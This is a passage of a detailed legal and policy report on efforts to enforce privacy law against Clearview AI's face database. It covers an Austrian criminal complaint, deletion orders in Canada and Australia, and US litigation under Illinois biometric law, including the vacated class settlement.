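A fine on a manager is still a foreign penalty, and a New York court would have the same grounds to refuse to enforce it. The threat depends on the manager owning something in Europe or wanting to. Someone who might one day work for a European company, buy a house in Portugal or hold shares through a bank in Amsterdam has more to lose than Clearview does. A fine on someone with no such plans would also go unpaid.

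The authority confirmed to Solomon in April 2025 that it was looking into directors' liability, but gave few details. It had also urged Dutch lawmakers to consider criminal penalties in such cases and to find ways of enforcing EU fines outside the bloc. By early December 2026, more than two years after Wolfsen's announcement, no result was public.

### The criminal complaint in Austria

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a complaint asking Austrian prosecutors to investigate Clearview's scraping as a crime. Prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone. Some coverage, including PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, wrongly described the complaint as charges.

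Article 84 of the GDPR allows member states to add their own penalties for breaches, including criminal ones. Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, for example, makes it a crime for people to use personal data they obtained unlawfully, against others' legitimate interest in keeping it confidential, if they intend to make an unlawful profit or to harm someone's right to data protection. The maximum sentence is one year in prison.

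The complaint names the company and its managers. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, argued that prosecutors should be able to handle the theft of billions of people's data, since "we even run cross-border criminal procedures for stolen bikes". According to noyb, a criminal case would let authorities use the full range of criminal procedure, including EU-wide measures, and managers could face jail, particularly if they travelled to Europe.

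Section 63's maximum sentence of 12 months limits where a suspect can be arrested. It is just long enough for a European arrest warrant, which requires a maximum of at least 12 months and obliges police in other EU countries to detain the suspect. Another country may still refuse to hand the suspect over if the conduct is not a crime there. Extradition from the United States requires a maximum of more than one year, which section 63 does not meet, and the conduct must also be a crime under American law, which scraping public photographs probably is not. A Clearview manager would therefore be safe from arrest in New York but might be arrested while changing planes in Frankfurt.

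Prosecutors could start from the Austrian authority's decision of May 2023, which found that Clearview had unlawfully processed a complainant's data for purely commercial reasons. A criminal court would also have to identify which managers made the decisions and be satisfied that they intended to make an unlawful profit. Clearview's lawyers could reply that the managers sincerely believed European law did not apply to them. That defence has some credibility because Clearview won the first round of its British case, which is still under appeal. Prosecutors would also have to show that the offence took place in Austria, although the crawler and the staff are in the United States.

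Clearview did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the complaint (*Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). By early December 2026, 13 months after noyb filed it, there was no public sign that prosecutors had opened an investigation or rejected the case.

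## Getting faces deleted and keeping them out of the database

Even if Clearview paid every fine, the faces would stay in its database. A deletion order requires Clearview to remove them, but as far as public records show, no regulator has confirmed that Clearview carried one out.

### What an order has to cover

An order has to cover everything the company holds about a face: the image, the template, the source link and the page's description. Deleting the template stops searches from finding the face, but if the company keeps the image, it can compute a new template in a fraction of a second. The order that the Hamburg authority planned in 2021 had this weakness because it covered Matthias Marx's template but not his photographs. An order also has to forbid new collection, or the crawler may copy the same picture again on its next visit.

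In December 2021, three Canadian provinces issued orders to Clearview AI that address both deletion and further collection. Quebec's regulator told the company to stop compiling files on people, stop collecting images and making templates without consent, and destroy existing material within 90 days, according to the Commission d'accès à l'information's *La Commission ordonne à Clearview AI de cesser ses pratiques*. British Columbia's order requires the company to make "best efforts" to stop collecting images and templates of people in the province and to delete those it already has.

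British Columbia's order does not mention the neural network that Clearview trained on photographs of faces. Regulators can order a company to delete such a network. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage app, delete the face recognition models it had built from its users' pictures.

### Finding the residents of one country

Privacy regulators protect people in a particular place, but a scraped photograph seldom shows where its subject lives. A company can look for clues such as a web address ending in .ca, a place name in a caption, or the coordinates that phones store in picture files, though most social networks remove the coordinates. Any of these clues can mislead. A search for pictures taken in Canada, for example, would include foreign tourists and miss Canadians photographed abroad.

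Clearview has used location clues before. In 2020, while facing a lawsuit in Illinois, it told a federal court that it had blocked searches of pictures whose data placed them in that state. It also promised to stop making templates from such pictures and to skip websites with words like "Chicago" in their addresses.

A filter of this kind would remove many pictures but hide few people. Suppose 1 percent of Clearview's 70 billion images show Canadian residents and the filter catches 60 percent of those. It would remove 420 million images and leave 280 million. If it missed pictures at random, only about 6 in 1,000 people with ten pictures in the database would have all ten removed, and the rest would still turn up in a search.

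Clearview could do better by searching for each Canadian resident by face. Given one picture of a resident, its search can find most of the other pictures of that person. At the server prices that Terence Liu, its head of engineering, has published, one search for each of Canada's roughly 41 million residents would cost about $1,100. The hard part is getting a photograph of every resident. The Canadian government has passport pictures of many of them, but it would be unlikely to send those to a company that its privacy commissioner accuses of mass surveillance.

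Deleting some other people's pictures by mistake would do Clearview little harm. If the filter also removed 1 percent of everyone else's pictures, the company would lose about 700 million images, which it would replace in less than a month at its recent rate of growth. The difficulty of deleting exactly the right pictures is therefore a weak excuse for not using such a filter.

### Why a blocked face needs a template

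A picture deleted from the database usually remains online, where the crawler can find it again. Blocking its web address fails as soon as someone posts the picture elsewhere. Blocking the face works better, but the company then has to keep a template of the person and compare every newly scraped face with it.

A company that must stop emailing someone can keep a scrambled version of the address that is useful only for checking exact matches. This method does not work with faces, because two photographs of the same person never produce exactly the same template. Researchers have developed ways to compare encrypted templates, which would reduce the risk from a leak, but the company would still hold data about the person's face.

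A regulator could accept this and let the company keep a blocklist only for that purpose. But the company must still compute a template of every new face before it knows which ones to discard. If computing a template without consent is unlawful, as European authorities have found, a blocklist cannot make the crawler lawful.

A blocklist would wrongly discard few pictures of other people. Clearview's collection has recently grown by about 0.9 billion images a month. If each image contains one face, and the software makes one false match per 5 billion comparisons, as the best software did on mugshots, a blocklist of one million people would discard about 180,000 pictures of other people a month, or one in 5,000. The larger risk is that software set this strictly would miss old, blurred or sideways pictures, and each missed picture would put the person back into the search results.

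### Checking that the company has obeyed

A regulator could check by sampling whether faces had been deleted. It might recruit 300 residents whose pictures Clearview had returned in the past and have someone search for each of them after the deadline. If none were found, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of similar residents could still be found.

If Clearview runs those searches, though, it learns who the 300 volunteers are and could remove only them. A police force with an account could run them without warning the company, but Clearview's customers are mostly American agencies with little reason to help a foreign regulator, and its terms may forbid such searches.

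A clean result would also not show whether Clearview had deleted the data or only hidden it. The Illinois measures included blocking clients' searches from examining some faces, which does not require deleting anything. An inspector would need to see the stored files, the backups and the logs. The company's assurances are a poor substitute, since in Marx's case it sent a second report apparently made with a photograph it claimed to have deleted.

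### Opt-out forms

Clearview lets residents of Illinois and some other US states remove themselves by submitting a form. An Illinois resident uploads a photograph, and the company blocks matching faces from its search results. Under a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, Clearview must maintain the Illinois form and spend $50,000 advertising it, which is less than half a cent for each of the state's roughly 12.5 million residents.

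People who fill in an opt-out form tell the company where they live, so it doesn't have to work that out, and they supply the photograph that a blocklist needs. A form that works is worth filling in for someone with a particular reason to worry, such as a person hiding from a violent former partner who uses a consumer face-search service.

The forms are an inadequate replacement for a deletion order. Most people have never heard of Clearview, and those who apply must send it another photograph. The database would still cover everyone who did not apply. Applicants cannot check the result because only customers can search the database. A person's failure to object also does not give the company the legal basis that European law requires.

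### Canada: leaving the market and keeping the faces

In February 2020 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec opened a joint investigation into Clearview, whose Canadian clients included the RCMP, the national police. The company withdrew from Canada in July 2020. In February 2021 the commissioners concluded that it had broken the law in all four jurisdictions. They recommended that it stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting the faces of people in Canada, and delete those it had. Clearview answered that it no longer had clients there, and that the other two recommendations were unjustified and impossible to follow.

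When Clearview withdrew from Canada, it stopped serving Canadian customers but kept its pictures of Canadians. It also went on collecting faces worldwide, including in British Columbia, according to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). Police in Texas, for example, could still search for people from Vancouver.

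Mondaq's *Alberta court clarifies consent and publicly available information in Clearview AI decision* explains that the federal commissioner can only make recommendations, while the three provincial commissioners can give orders. Before issuing his order, the British Columbia commissioner asked why Clearview could not take the steps it had offered in Illinois. Clearview answered only that it could not. Biometric Update's *Canadian court upholds Clearview biometric data ban* adds that, according to the company, even the Illinois measures would not guarantee compliance with the recommendations. That is probably true, and a good reason to order "best efforts", as the commissioner then did.

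Clearview challenged all three orders in court, and the British Columbia case produced the most detailed ruling. In December 2024 the province's Supreme Court, a trial court, upheld the order and dismissed Clearview's "bald assertion" that it could not repeat the Illinois measures. The Court of Appeal agreed in February 2026.

#### Why the provinces could regulate a company that had left

A Canadian province can regulate an outside company only if the company has a "real and substantial connection" to the province. Clearview had such a connection to British Columbia until July 2020 because it marketed its service there. The company argued that the connection ended when it left, since otherwise a single free trial would bind it permanently. The judges replied that a regulator can still issue orders over what a company did while it was there, including orders about its future conduct.

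Clearview said that its collection of British Columbians' faces in the years after the withdrawal was incidental, because its crawler ignores location. The judges instead found that access to the province was essential to Clearview, because its business depends on collecting faces from everywhere and it had said that it could not leave British Columbia out. Clearview's claim that it cannot filter by place may help it resist a deletion order, but the claim also helped establish that the province's law applied.

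Clearview also warned that the law would now apply to any company in the world whose crawler picked up one photograph of one British Columbian. The judges answered that Clearview's case concerned the systematic collection of billions of images. They could point to a 2015 precedent in which the same court held that Google was doing business in the province partly because its crawler gathered information there. Their answer still leaves unclear how much scraping is enough for the law to apply, which matters to smaller companies.

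#### Whether a public photograph is free to take

The privacy laws of both provinces let companies use some "publicly available" information without consent. British Columbia's regulations list phone directories, professional directories, public registries and publications "including a magazine, book or newspaper". Clearview argued that a public social media page is also a publication. The British Columbia judges accepted the commissioner's narrower reading, which distinguishes newspapers and magazines written by authors from social media pages, where users create the content themselves and can change or remove it later.

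Clearview did better on this point in Alberta, though it still lost. On 8 May 2025 Justice Colin Feasby of the Court of King's Bench held that the province's consent rules violated freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, because their exception for public information was too narrow. Sookman (2025, *Privacy, internet scraping and Canadian privacy law*) called the decision a "bombshell" and read it as allowing search engines to collect what people publish about themselves. According to the law firm Dentons, Feasby accepted that scraping by a bot can be protected expression if it is part of a process that conveys meaning.

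The order survived because Alberta's law also requires a company to have a reasonable purpose, whether or not the information is public. Scassa, in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, calls the result a partial victory for the commissioner. The ruling on purpose may be more useful to regulators elsewhere because a rule about purpose can single out mass identification, while a rule against scraping public pages would also affect search engines and researchers and invite a free speech challenge. In their joint report, the commissioners found Clearview's purpose unreasonable partly because it was unrelated to why people had posted their pictures, and because most of those people would never be involved in a crime.

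The Alberta Court of Appeal upheld the order on 4 December 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). The judges relied on Clearview's marketing in the province before July 2020 and on how the company had set up its business, which meant it could not avoid collecting Albertans' faces. The Court of Quebec had ruled earlier in 2026 that Quebec's law also applied, so Clearview has now lost in all three provinces.

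In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the British Columbia case, and the parties finished their written arguments in June, according to the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). The court had not published a decision on that request by early December. Clearview also has 60 days to ask the court to review the Alberta ruling.

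If Clearview loses there too, the provinces will still have to make it comply. Alberta and British Columbia law caps the fine for a company that disobeys an order at C$100,000. Since 2023, Quebec law has allowed fines of up to C$25 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Any of these fines would meet the same resistance in New York as the European ones. Five years after the orders, there is no public sign that Clearview has deleted Canadians' faces, and its collection has grown from more than 10 billion images to more than 70 billion.

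### Australia: an order that nobody pursued

Australia's regulator won its case against Clearview faster than the Canadian regulators won theirs, but then stopped pursuing it. Clearview had given Australian police officers free trials between October 2019 and March 2020. In October 2021, after a joint investigation with the British ICO, Information Commissioner Angelene Falk found that Clearview had collected Australians' sensitive information without consent and by unfair means. She ordered it to stop collecting faces and templates from people in Australia and to destroy those it held within 90 days.

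Clearview appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider the whole decision. In May 2023 the tribunal rejected Clearview's claim that it did no business in Australia, because its crawler repeatedly collected images from servers there and its business depended on collecting them. The tribunal also upheld the central finding that Clearview had gathered sensitive information without consent. By then Clearview's database held 30 billion images.

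Clearview withdrew its case in August 2023, before the tribunal had finished it, so Falk's order stayed in force. Parliament had meanwhile made such cases easier for regulators, who since December 2022 have not had to show that a foreign company collected or held the information in Australia.

A year later, in August 2024, the new Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that she would take no further action against Clearview. She cited the proceedings against the company in other countries and the resources already used in the litigation. She also called its practices troubling and said they were becoming more common as companies gathered data for generative AI.

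Kind had practical reasons for not enforcing the order. An Australian commissioner who wants to enforce an order has to go to the Federal Court, which decides for itself whether the company broke the law. She would have had to prove the case again and, because Clearview had no assets in Australia, then take the judgment to New York. Her decision nevertheless showed other companies that they could withdraw an appeal, ignore the order and face no further action. No public evidence shows that Clearview ever deleted Australians' pictures.

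### Whether deletion would end the business

According to Burt, Clearview warned in its British appeal that a deletion order could end its business. The warning is plausible only if the company cannot tell whose faces are British. In that case, the only sure way to comply with the 2022 notice is to delete everything. A regulator responsible for less than 1 percent of the world's population would then have shut down a service that American police use lawfully.

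Clearview's other statements fit this argument poorly. In its British Columbia appeal, it argued that people from the province "likely form a miniscule proportion" of its database. Both claims could be true, since a tiny group can be hard to separate from a large one. But Clearview also offered to filter out Illinois, which has about 12.5 million people. Many UK residents could be found in the same way, from .uk addresses, captions and the names of schools and employers.

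The British regulator could also answer that it is too early to discuss the consequences, because the First-tier panel would consider them if the regulator wins on jurisdiction. The panel could replace a demand for complete deletion with a "best efforts" requirement like Canada's, backed by an audit. That would remove most of Clearview's argument, but it would leave many British faces in the database.

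A regulator who thinks the whole business is unlawful might say it doesn't matter if an order forces the company to close, since courts regularly order companies to stop doing things that are their only source of income. That argument is strong in a country where the company operates, but weaker when the order would also determine what police in Ohio may use. This is one reason deletion by region, even if it misses some faces, has a better chance of surviving in court.

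### What the websites can do

The websites that publish the photographs are closer to the scraping than any regulator. The Canadian commissioners noted in their joint report that Clearview kept collecting photographs after Google, Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and others demanded in early 2020 that it stop. There is no public sign that any of these companies sued.

Their chances in court were uncertain. LinkedIn had tried to shut out hiQ Labs, a company that scraped public profiles to predict which employees might quit. In 2019 and again in 2022, a federal appeals court in California held that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. LinkedIn then won on its contract claim in November 2022, when a judge found that hiQ had breached the site's user agreement. A month later hiQ, which had largely stopped operating,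 settled the case and accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to destroy the scraped data.

Two later cases went against the platforms. In January 2024 a judge held that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit Bright Data, an Israeli data company, from scraping public pages while logged out, because the terms governed people's use of their accounts. Meta, which owns both sites, then dropped the case. In May 2024 another judge dismissed X's original complaint against the same company. He reasoned that federal copyright law bars X from using state law claims to control the copying of posts whose copyright belongs to its users.

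A company like Clearview that collects only publicly accessible pages can therefore argue that it never accepted anyone's terms. The person who took a photograph may have a better claim than the website showing it. According to Mach, a photographer in Quebec has proposed a class action that accuses Clearview of infringing her copyright and that of other Canadians. But copyright protects whoever took the picture, who is often not the person in it.

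Websites can also make scraping harder by limiting how many pages a visitor may open in an hour, detecting automated behaviour, or showing photographs only to logged-in users. A login requirement offers the most protection because it forces a scraper either to accept the site's terms or to use fake accounts, and using fake accounts was part of what hiQ did wrong. But it also hides pages from search engines and from visitors without an account, so platforms that depend on traffic are reluctant to require logins.

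Privacy regulators have been pressing social media platforms to do more to stop scraping. In August 2023 twelve authorities, including those of Australia, Canada and the UK, issued a joint statement to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, LinkedIn, Weibo and X. They said that personal data is still protected when it is publicly accessible, and that platforms have a duty to guard it against unlawful scraping. They recommended rate limits, bot detection, legal action against scrapers, and telling users when scraping amounts to a data breach. In October 2024, after talks with the companies, a larger group of authorities added in a second statement that platforms must follow the same laws when they use their own users' data to train AI.

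The statements are not binding, but they refer to laws that are. In November 2022 the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €265 million for not building enough protection into its tools, after scrapers had collected the details of about 533 million Facebook users and the data had leaked. The fine is almost three times what the EU authorities have demanded from Clearview, and the Irish authority can enforce it because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. The case concerned phone numbers and profile details, and no authority is publicly known to have fined a platform for letting others scrape faces. Such a fine could protect only pictures that have not yet been copied, because those Clearview already has stay on its servers indefinitely, even if users delete the originals.

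## Suing where the company has assets: the United States

Clearview has its offices, bank accounts and paying customers in the United States, so a claimant who wins a judgment there has something to collect, unlike the European authorities, whose fines remain unpaid. Finding a law to sue under is harder, because most states do not let people sue over face templates. Illinois does, and Clearview's two main settlements came from lawsuits under that state's law.

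### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025), summarised the main duties of a private company:

- It must get a person's written consent before it collects or otherwise obtains their biometric data.
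- It may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data.
- It may disclose the data only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant.
- It must protect the data with reasonable care.

The ban on selling has no exception for consent, so a company that had consent from every person in its database still could not sell their templates.

Anyone can sue a company that violates their rights. The statutory damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or the person's actual loss if that is higher. The court can also award lawyers' fees and order the company to change its conduct. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that claimants need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. It is less clear whether judges may award less than the full sums.

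The law binds only private entities, so it does not cover state and local police. It also exempts contractors of a state agency or local government while they work for that body. Clearview could invoke this exemption when it runs a search for a city's police. The exemption fits the scraping less well, because the company collects faces before any agency asks about them. It also does not mention federal agencies.

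### A bill larger than the company

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that a company breaks the law each time it scans someone without consent. The case concerned fingerprint scans of workers at the restaurant chain White Castle, which estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 people. State lawmakers responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery, however often the company repeats the same collection. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states applied the limit in April 2026 to cases already pending. Those cases include the class action against Clearview, which dates from 2020.

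For one million people, about 8 percent of the state's population, the change looks like this:

| Method of counting | Negligent ($1,000) | Reckless or intentional ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Once per scan, assuming ten pictures of each person | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Once per person | $1 billion | $5 billion |

Clearview was worth $225 million, according to a January 2024 estimate. Even under the counting method that produces the lower total, it would owe 4 to 22 times that amount. Payments of $5,000 each to 45,000 people would equal the company's entire value.

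The 2024 amendment could decide whether an employer with a few thousand workers survives a lawsuit, but it makes almost no difference to Clearview, which could not pay under either method of calculating damages. Wayne Andersen, a retired federal judge who mediated between Clearview and the people suing it, concluded that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. Some of its lenders also had a security interest in its technology, so in a bankruptcy they would be paid from the value of that technology before anyone whose face Clearview had scraped.

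Bankruptcy would not necessarily remove the faces from the database either. The database makes the technology valuable, so the lenders would have a strong incentive to sell the technology to a buyer who would keep running it.

### The civil liberties settlement

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020. It sought a court order to change the company's conduct rather than damages, so Clearview's lack of money mattered less.

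According to *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in DAIL's database of AI lawsuits, Clearview tried to escape the case by closing the accounts of all non-government users and all customers in Illinois, then arguing that the state's courts had no power over it. The argument failed, and the two sides settled in May 2022.

The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving any private company or individual in the country access to its database, paid or free, except in compliance with the Illinois law. The ban also covers government employees acting outside their official capacity, which rules out the free trials that Clearview once gave to individual officers. For five years, Clearview may not serve state or local agencies in Illinois. The company also had to set up the opt-out form for Illinois residents.

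Much of the settlement only made permanent what Clearview had already done in 2020. The court order still adds protection, because Clearview could have reversed its own decision once the publicity faded, and a judge can punish a breach. The settlement closed off a market that had included Walmart and Macy's. It is the clearest case of a legal measure limiting who can search the database, and the limit applies far beyond Illinois.

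The settlement left Clearview's main business intact. The company can still scrape faces, keep its templates, and sell searches to federal agencies and to police in the other 49 states. The order also doesn't stop it from selling its matching software without the database. The five-year ban on selling to Illinois agencies expires in May 2027.

By March 2025, Clearview had extended its opt-out form to twelve states, including California, Colorado and Virginia, after those states passed laws covering biometric data. The form places little burden on the company, but the pattern suggests that Clearview changes its practices when a state passes a specific rule that it can enforce against the company.

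### A stake in the company instead of cash

Lawyers filed the first class action against Clearview on 22 January 2020, four days after *The New York Times* exposed the company. Federal judges later combined eleven such cases before Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago. The class included almost everyone in the US whose face had appeared online, with separate groups for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, whose state laws offered extra claims.

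Talks in 2022 broke down because the claimants wanted a large payment that Clearview said it could not make. When talks resumed in 2023, the parties agreed from the start that the class would get a share of the company's value. They settled on 23 percent, worth an estimated $51.75 million as of January 2024. Coleman gave the deal final approval on 20 March 2025.

The class would receive money if Clearview went public, merged, or sold itself. Otherwise, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the class's right to a third party or, by 30 September 2027, demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the approval. Lawyers would take 39.1 percent of any money received. The rest would be divided among the claimants, with ten shares for each person from Illinois, five for each person from California, New York or Virginia, and one for each person from elsewhere.

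The administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. If 100,000 people claimed, distributed across the country in proportion to population, and the stake sold for $51.75 million, each Illinois claimant would get about $1,480, each claimant from the other three named states about $740, and everyone else about $150. The payments are that large only because so few people claimed. Even at the top of the administrator's range, fewer than one in 2,500 US residents would have been paid. The administrator relied on online advertisements because it could not write to people whose names Clearview does not know.

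The revenue option was worth far less than the 23 percent stake. If Clearview earned $10 million a year, an assumed figure slightly above the government contracts reported in 2025, 17 percent of its revenue over the two and a half years would be about $4.3 million. After lawyers' fees, the Illinois claimant would get around $120 and most others $12. To match the stake, Clearview would have needed revenue of about $120 million a year.

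The deal put no new limits on what Clearview does. A bipartisan group of states objected to this and wanted at least a nationwide opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). Objectors also disliked the incentive the deal created, since victims would be paid more if Clearview scanned more faces for more customers. Public Citizen, a consumer group whose lawyers represented two of the objectors, argues in *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* that the deal in effect made class members endorse the activity they had sued over. Another objector told the court that she did not care if Clearview went bankrupt, because she wanted the conduct to stop.

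The supporters' best answer was that the alternative to the deal might be nothing. *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal* (Bott, 2026) reports that when the appeal came up in January 2026, the judges pressed the objectors' lawyer to name a deal the objectors would consider fair, given the risk of bankruptcy.

### Why the appeal court threw out the deal

On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, vacated the approval. Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote for the three judges in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* that the process had left most of the class without anyone to speak for it. The settlement divided a fixed pot, so each extra dollar for Illinois residents came from other class members. Every class representative who approved the deal lived in one of the four favoured states, and no lawyer acted only for the rest of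 the country. The judges said that without separate negotiators, a court could not tell whether the ten-to-one ratio was fair.

They also noticed that all eight original representatives had refused the deal and that the lead lawyers had then replaced them with four new ones. Hamilton called this a potential red flag and told the lower court to look into the reasons if the parties settle again.

The rulings that matter most for other cases favored Clearview. The judges held that a settlement may pay with a share of the company, and that this one did not need to restrict Clearview's conduct. Illinois law could not support a nationwide order, and the ACLU settlement had already secured much of what an Illinois order could add. People outside the four states had only a claim for unjust enrichment, which would require Clearview to hand over profits it made unfairly. Hamilton called that claim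 speculative and could find no class action over biometric data where it had led to an order restricting a company's conduct.

He added that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. That is generous to the company, because BIPA requires written consent before collection, and letting people object afterwards is not the same as getting their consent. The remark shows how much the ACLU settlement had weakened the case for further restrictions, even though the settlement had not stopped the scraping.

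The case is back before Coleman, and no new settlement was public by early December 2026. The parties can easily repair the defect by appointing a representative and a lawyer for people outside the four states and renegotiating the ratios, so a similar deal may return. Coleman would then have to examine Clearview's revenue herself, because the appeal judges thought the settlement master would probably have to take the 17 percent if nobody had bought the company by the deadline. The parties would also need to move that deadline, since a deal approved in spring 2027 on the old terms would count only about six months of revenue.

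### The customers who could have paid

Clearview's private customers had much more money than Clearview. The class action named Macy's, the department store chain, as a defendant representing every private company that had used the service for security. In March 2022 Coleman refused to let Macy's appeal her decision upholding the claims, according to Law360's *In Re: Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*.

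The claimants then tried to add AT&T, Kohl's, Best Buy, Albertsons, Walmart and Home Depot as defendants. Coleman refused in August 2022 because they had waited too long. Some of the original representatives' lawyers still wanted to pursue Clearview's customers, but the 2025 settlement released Macy's without requiring it to pay anything. Coleman accepted this because the evidence showed that Macy's had held no biometric data itself and that Clearview had agreed to exclude Illinois residents from the searches it ran for Macy's.

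Macy's defence would help many customers, since a shop that uploads a picture and reads the results never touches the database. But uploading a shopper's picture causes a new template to be made, and a court could decide that the shop had obtained biometric data that way. This question has not been tested at trial in the Clearview litigation. Macy's has lost its release, at least for now, because the appeal court vacated the approval.

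### Free speech

Clearview's First Amendment defence compares the company to search engines such as Google, and it has some support in precedent. Some American courts have treated the ranking of search results as protected speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data about which drugs doctors prescribe.

Vermont sued Clearview in March 2020 under its consumer protection law. In *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc* (2020), the Vermont Superior Court doubted that the app was speech. The judge compared it to a program that automatically told traders when to buy or sell currency futures, which an earlier court had refused to protect as speech because it worked mechanically. She did not need to decide the point, because she thought Vermont's case would survive even if the app was speech.

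Courts apply the strictest test to laws that single out speech for its content. Vermont objected to how Clearview obtained and used the photographs, whatever they showed, so the judge applied a milder test with three parts:

1. The state must have a substantial interest, which here was its residents' privacy.
2. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression.
3. The measure must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

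On the last part, the state estimated that removing Vermonters would leave more than 99 percent of the database intact. The judge distinguished *Sorrell* because the law in that case barred particular speakers, the drug companies' marketers, from using data that others could use freely.

Judges in the ACLU case and the federal class action also let the Illinois claims go ahead over the same objection. In California, where activists are suing Clearview under the state constitution and other laws, an appeals court rejected the company's argument that the case should be thrown out early because it targeted protected speech. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reported in July 2025 that the trial would start on 1 March 2027. It would be the first time a jury has heard a case against Clearview.

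All of these were decisions to let a case continue. No American court has ruled on the defence after a trial, and the US Supreme Court has not considered it for face templates. A judge in Alberta accepted part of the argument under Canada's constitution, so the question is not settled.

### Photographs that were already public

Clearview also says that people gave up their privacy when they posted their pictures. Illinois's BIPA does not count photographs as biometric data, and Clearview could argue that a list of numbers derived from a photograph should not count either. But federal judges in Illinois had already rejected that argument in 2017, in cases against Google and the photo service Shutterfly. They reasoned that the law covers a scan of someone's face whether it is made from the person or from a picture.

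The Vermont judge gave a different reason. Many social media sites forbid scraping in their terms, so users could reasonably assume that nobody would put their photographs into a face search engine.

The defence that the photographs were public has been more successful against claims under general laws about fairness than against claims under face-data statutes, where claimants can largely ignore it. Hamilton was sceptical of the nationwide claim partly because nobody accused Clearview of hacking or deception, only of copying and analysing pictures that anyone could see. A legislature that wants to help its residents sue should therefore state in law that a photograph being public does not amount to consent. Texas did so in a law that took effect in January 2026, except where the people pictured made the photograph public themselves.

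### Section 230

In the Vermont case, Clearview also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what third parties post, so people normally cannot sue Facebook over a user's defamatory comment. Clearview argued that it was protected because other people had supplied all of its photographs.

The judge held that Vermont's claims concerned Clearview's own conduct, not the content of the photographs. Vermont objected to Clearview scraping the pictures, applying face recognition to them, protecting them poorly, and allegedly making misleading statements about its product. *Facial Recognition Database Vendor May Not Qualify for Section 230*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, noted that the Federal Trade Commission had also had some success in getting around the Section 230 defence. The reasoning should apply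 to any face search service, because the operator always creates the face templates itself.

### Suing a New York company from another state

A US court must have personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. Under the US Constitution, a company can face any lawsuit in its home state. In any other state, the case must arise from business that the company deliberately directed there.

In 2020, Judge Coleman ruled that Illinois courts had jurisdiction over Clearview and refused to move the cases to New York, according to Biometric Update's *Judge rejects Clearview AI's motion to move or dismiss biometric privacy suits*. Clearview had taken on customers in Illinois, and closing their accounts afterwards did not end that jurisdiction.

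Vermont had no such customers to point to. After a state court dismissed the original case because Vermont had filed it in the wrong county, the state sued again in April 2025, as the Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI* (2025) announced. In December 2025 Judge Daniel Richardson dismissed the new case too. In the Vermont Superior Court's *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc* (2025), he considered four links that the state had put forward:

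- Clearview holds data about Vermonters.
- The Department of Homeland Security, a customer, has an office in Vermont.
- Clearview once offered a free trial to a Vermont bank.
- Clearview registered with the state as a data broker in 2020.

Richardson accepted that Vermonters were probably in the database. But the constitutional test concerns what the company did in or towards the state, not where the people in its pictures live. The bank never became a customer, and he thought Clearview had registered only because it believed the statute required it. A company can therefore tell Vermont that it trades in Vermonters' data and still avoid a lawsuit there. A federal court in New Jersey had dismissed a case against Clearview for the same reason six months earlier.

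Meta had raised the same defence against Vermont and lost. About 40,000 Vermont teenagers use Instagram each month, and Meta has contracts with them and sells advertising aimed at them. In 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to stop the case (Valley News, 2026). It is odd that Vermont's courts can hear a case against a company that Vermonters chose to use but not against one that copied their faces without any dealings with them. "We aren't the purchaser; we are the purchased," Attorney General Charity Clark told VTDigger. She said her office was considering its options, and she called on state lawmakers to act.

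Courts in British Columbia and Australia reached the opposite conclusion because they counted the scraping itself as doing business in their territory. American courts have so far required more than scraping, so a scraper that refuses customers from a state can largely avoid being sued there.

Even when a court has jurisdiction, Illinois statutes generally do not apply to conduct outside Illinois. A claimant has to show that the violation took place "primarily and substantially" in the state. Judges consider where the claimant lives, where the harm occurred and where the company carried out its policy. Coleman let the claims against Clearview proceed despite this rule, but it was one reason she thought a nationwide order was unavailable.

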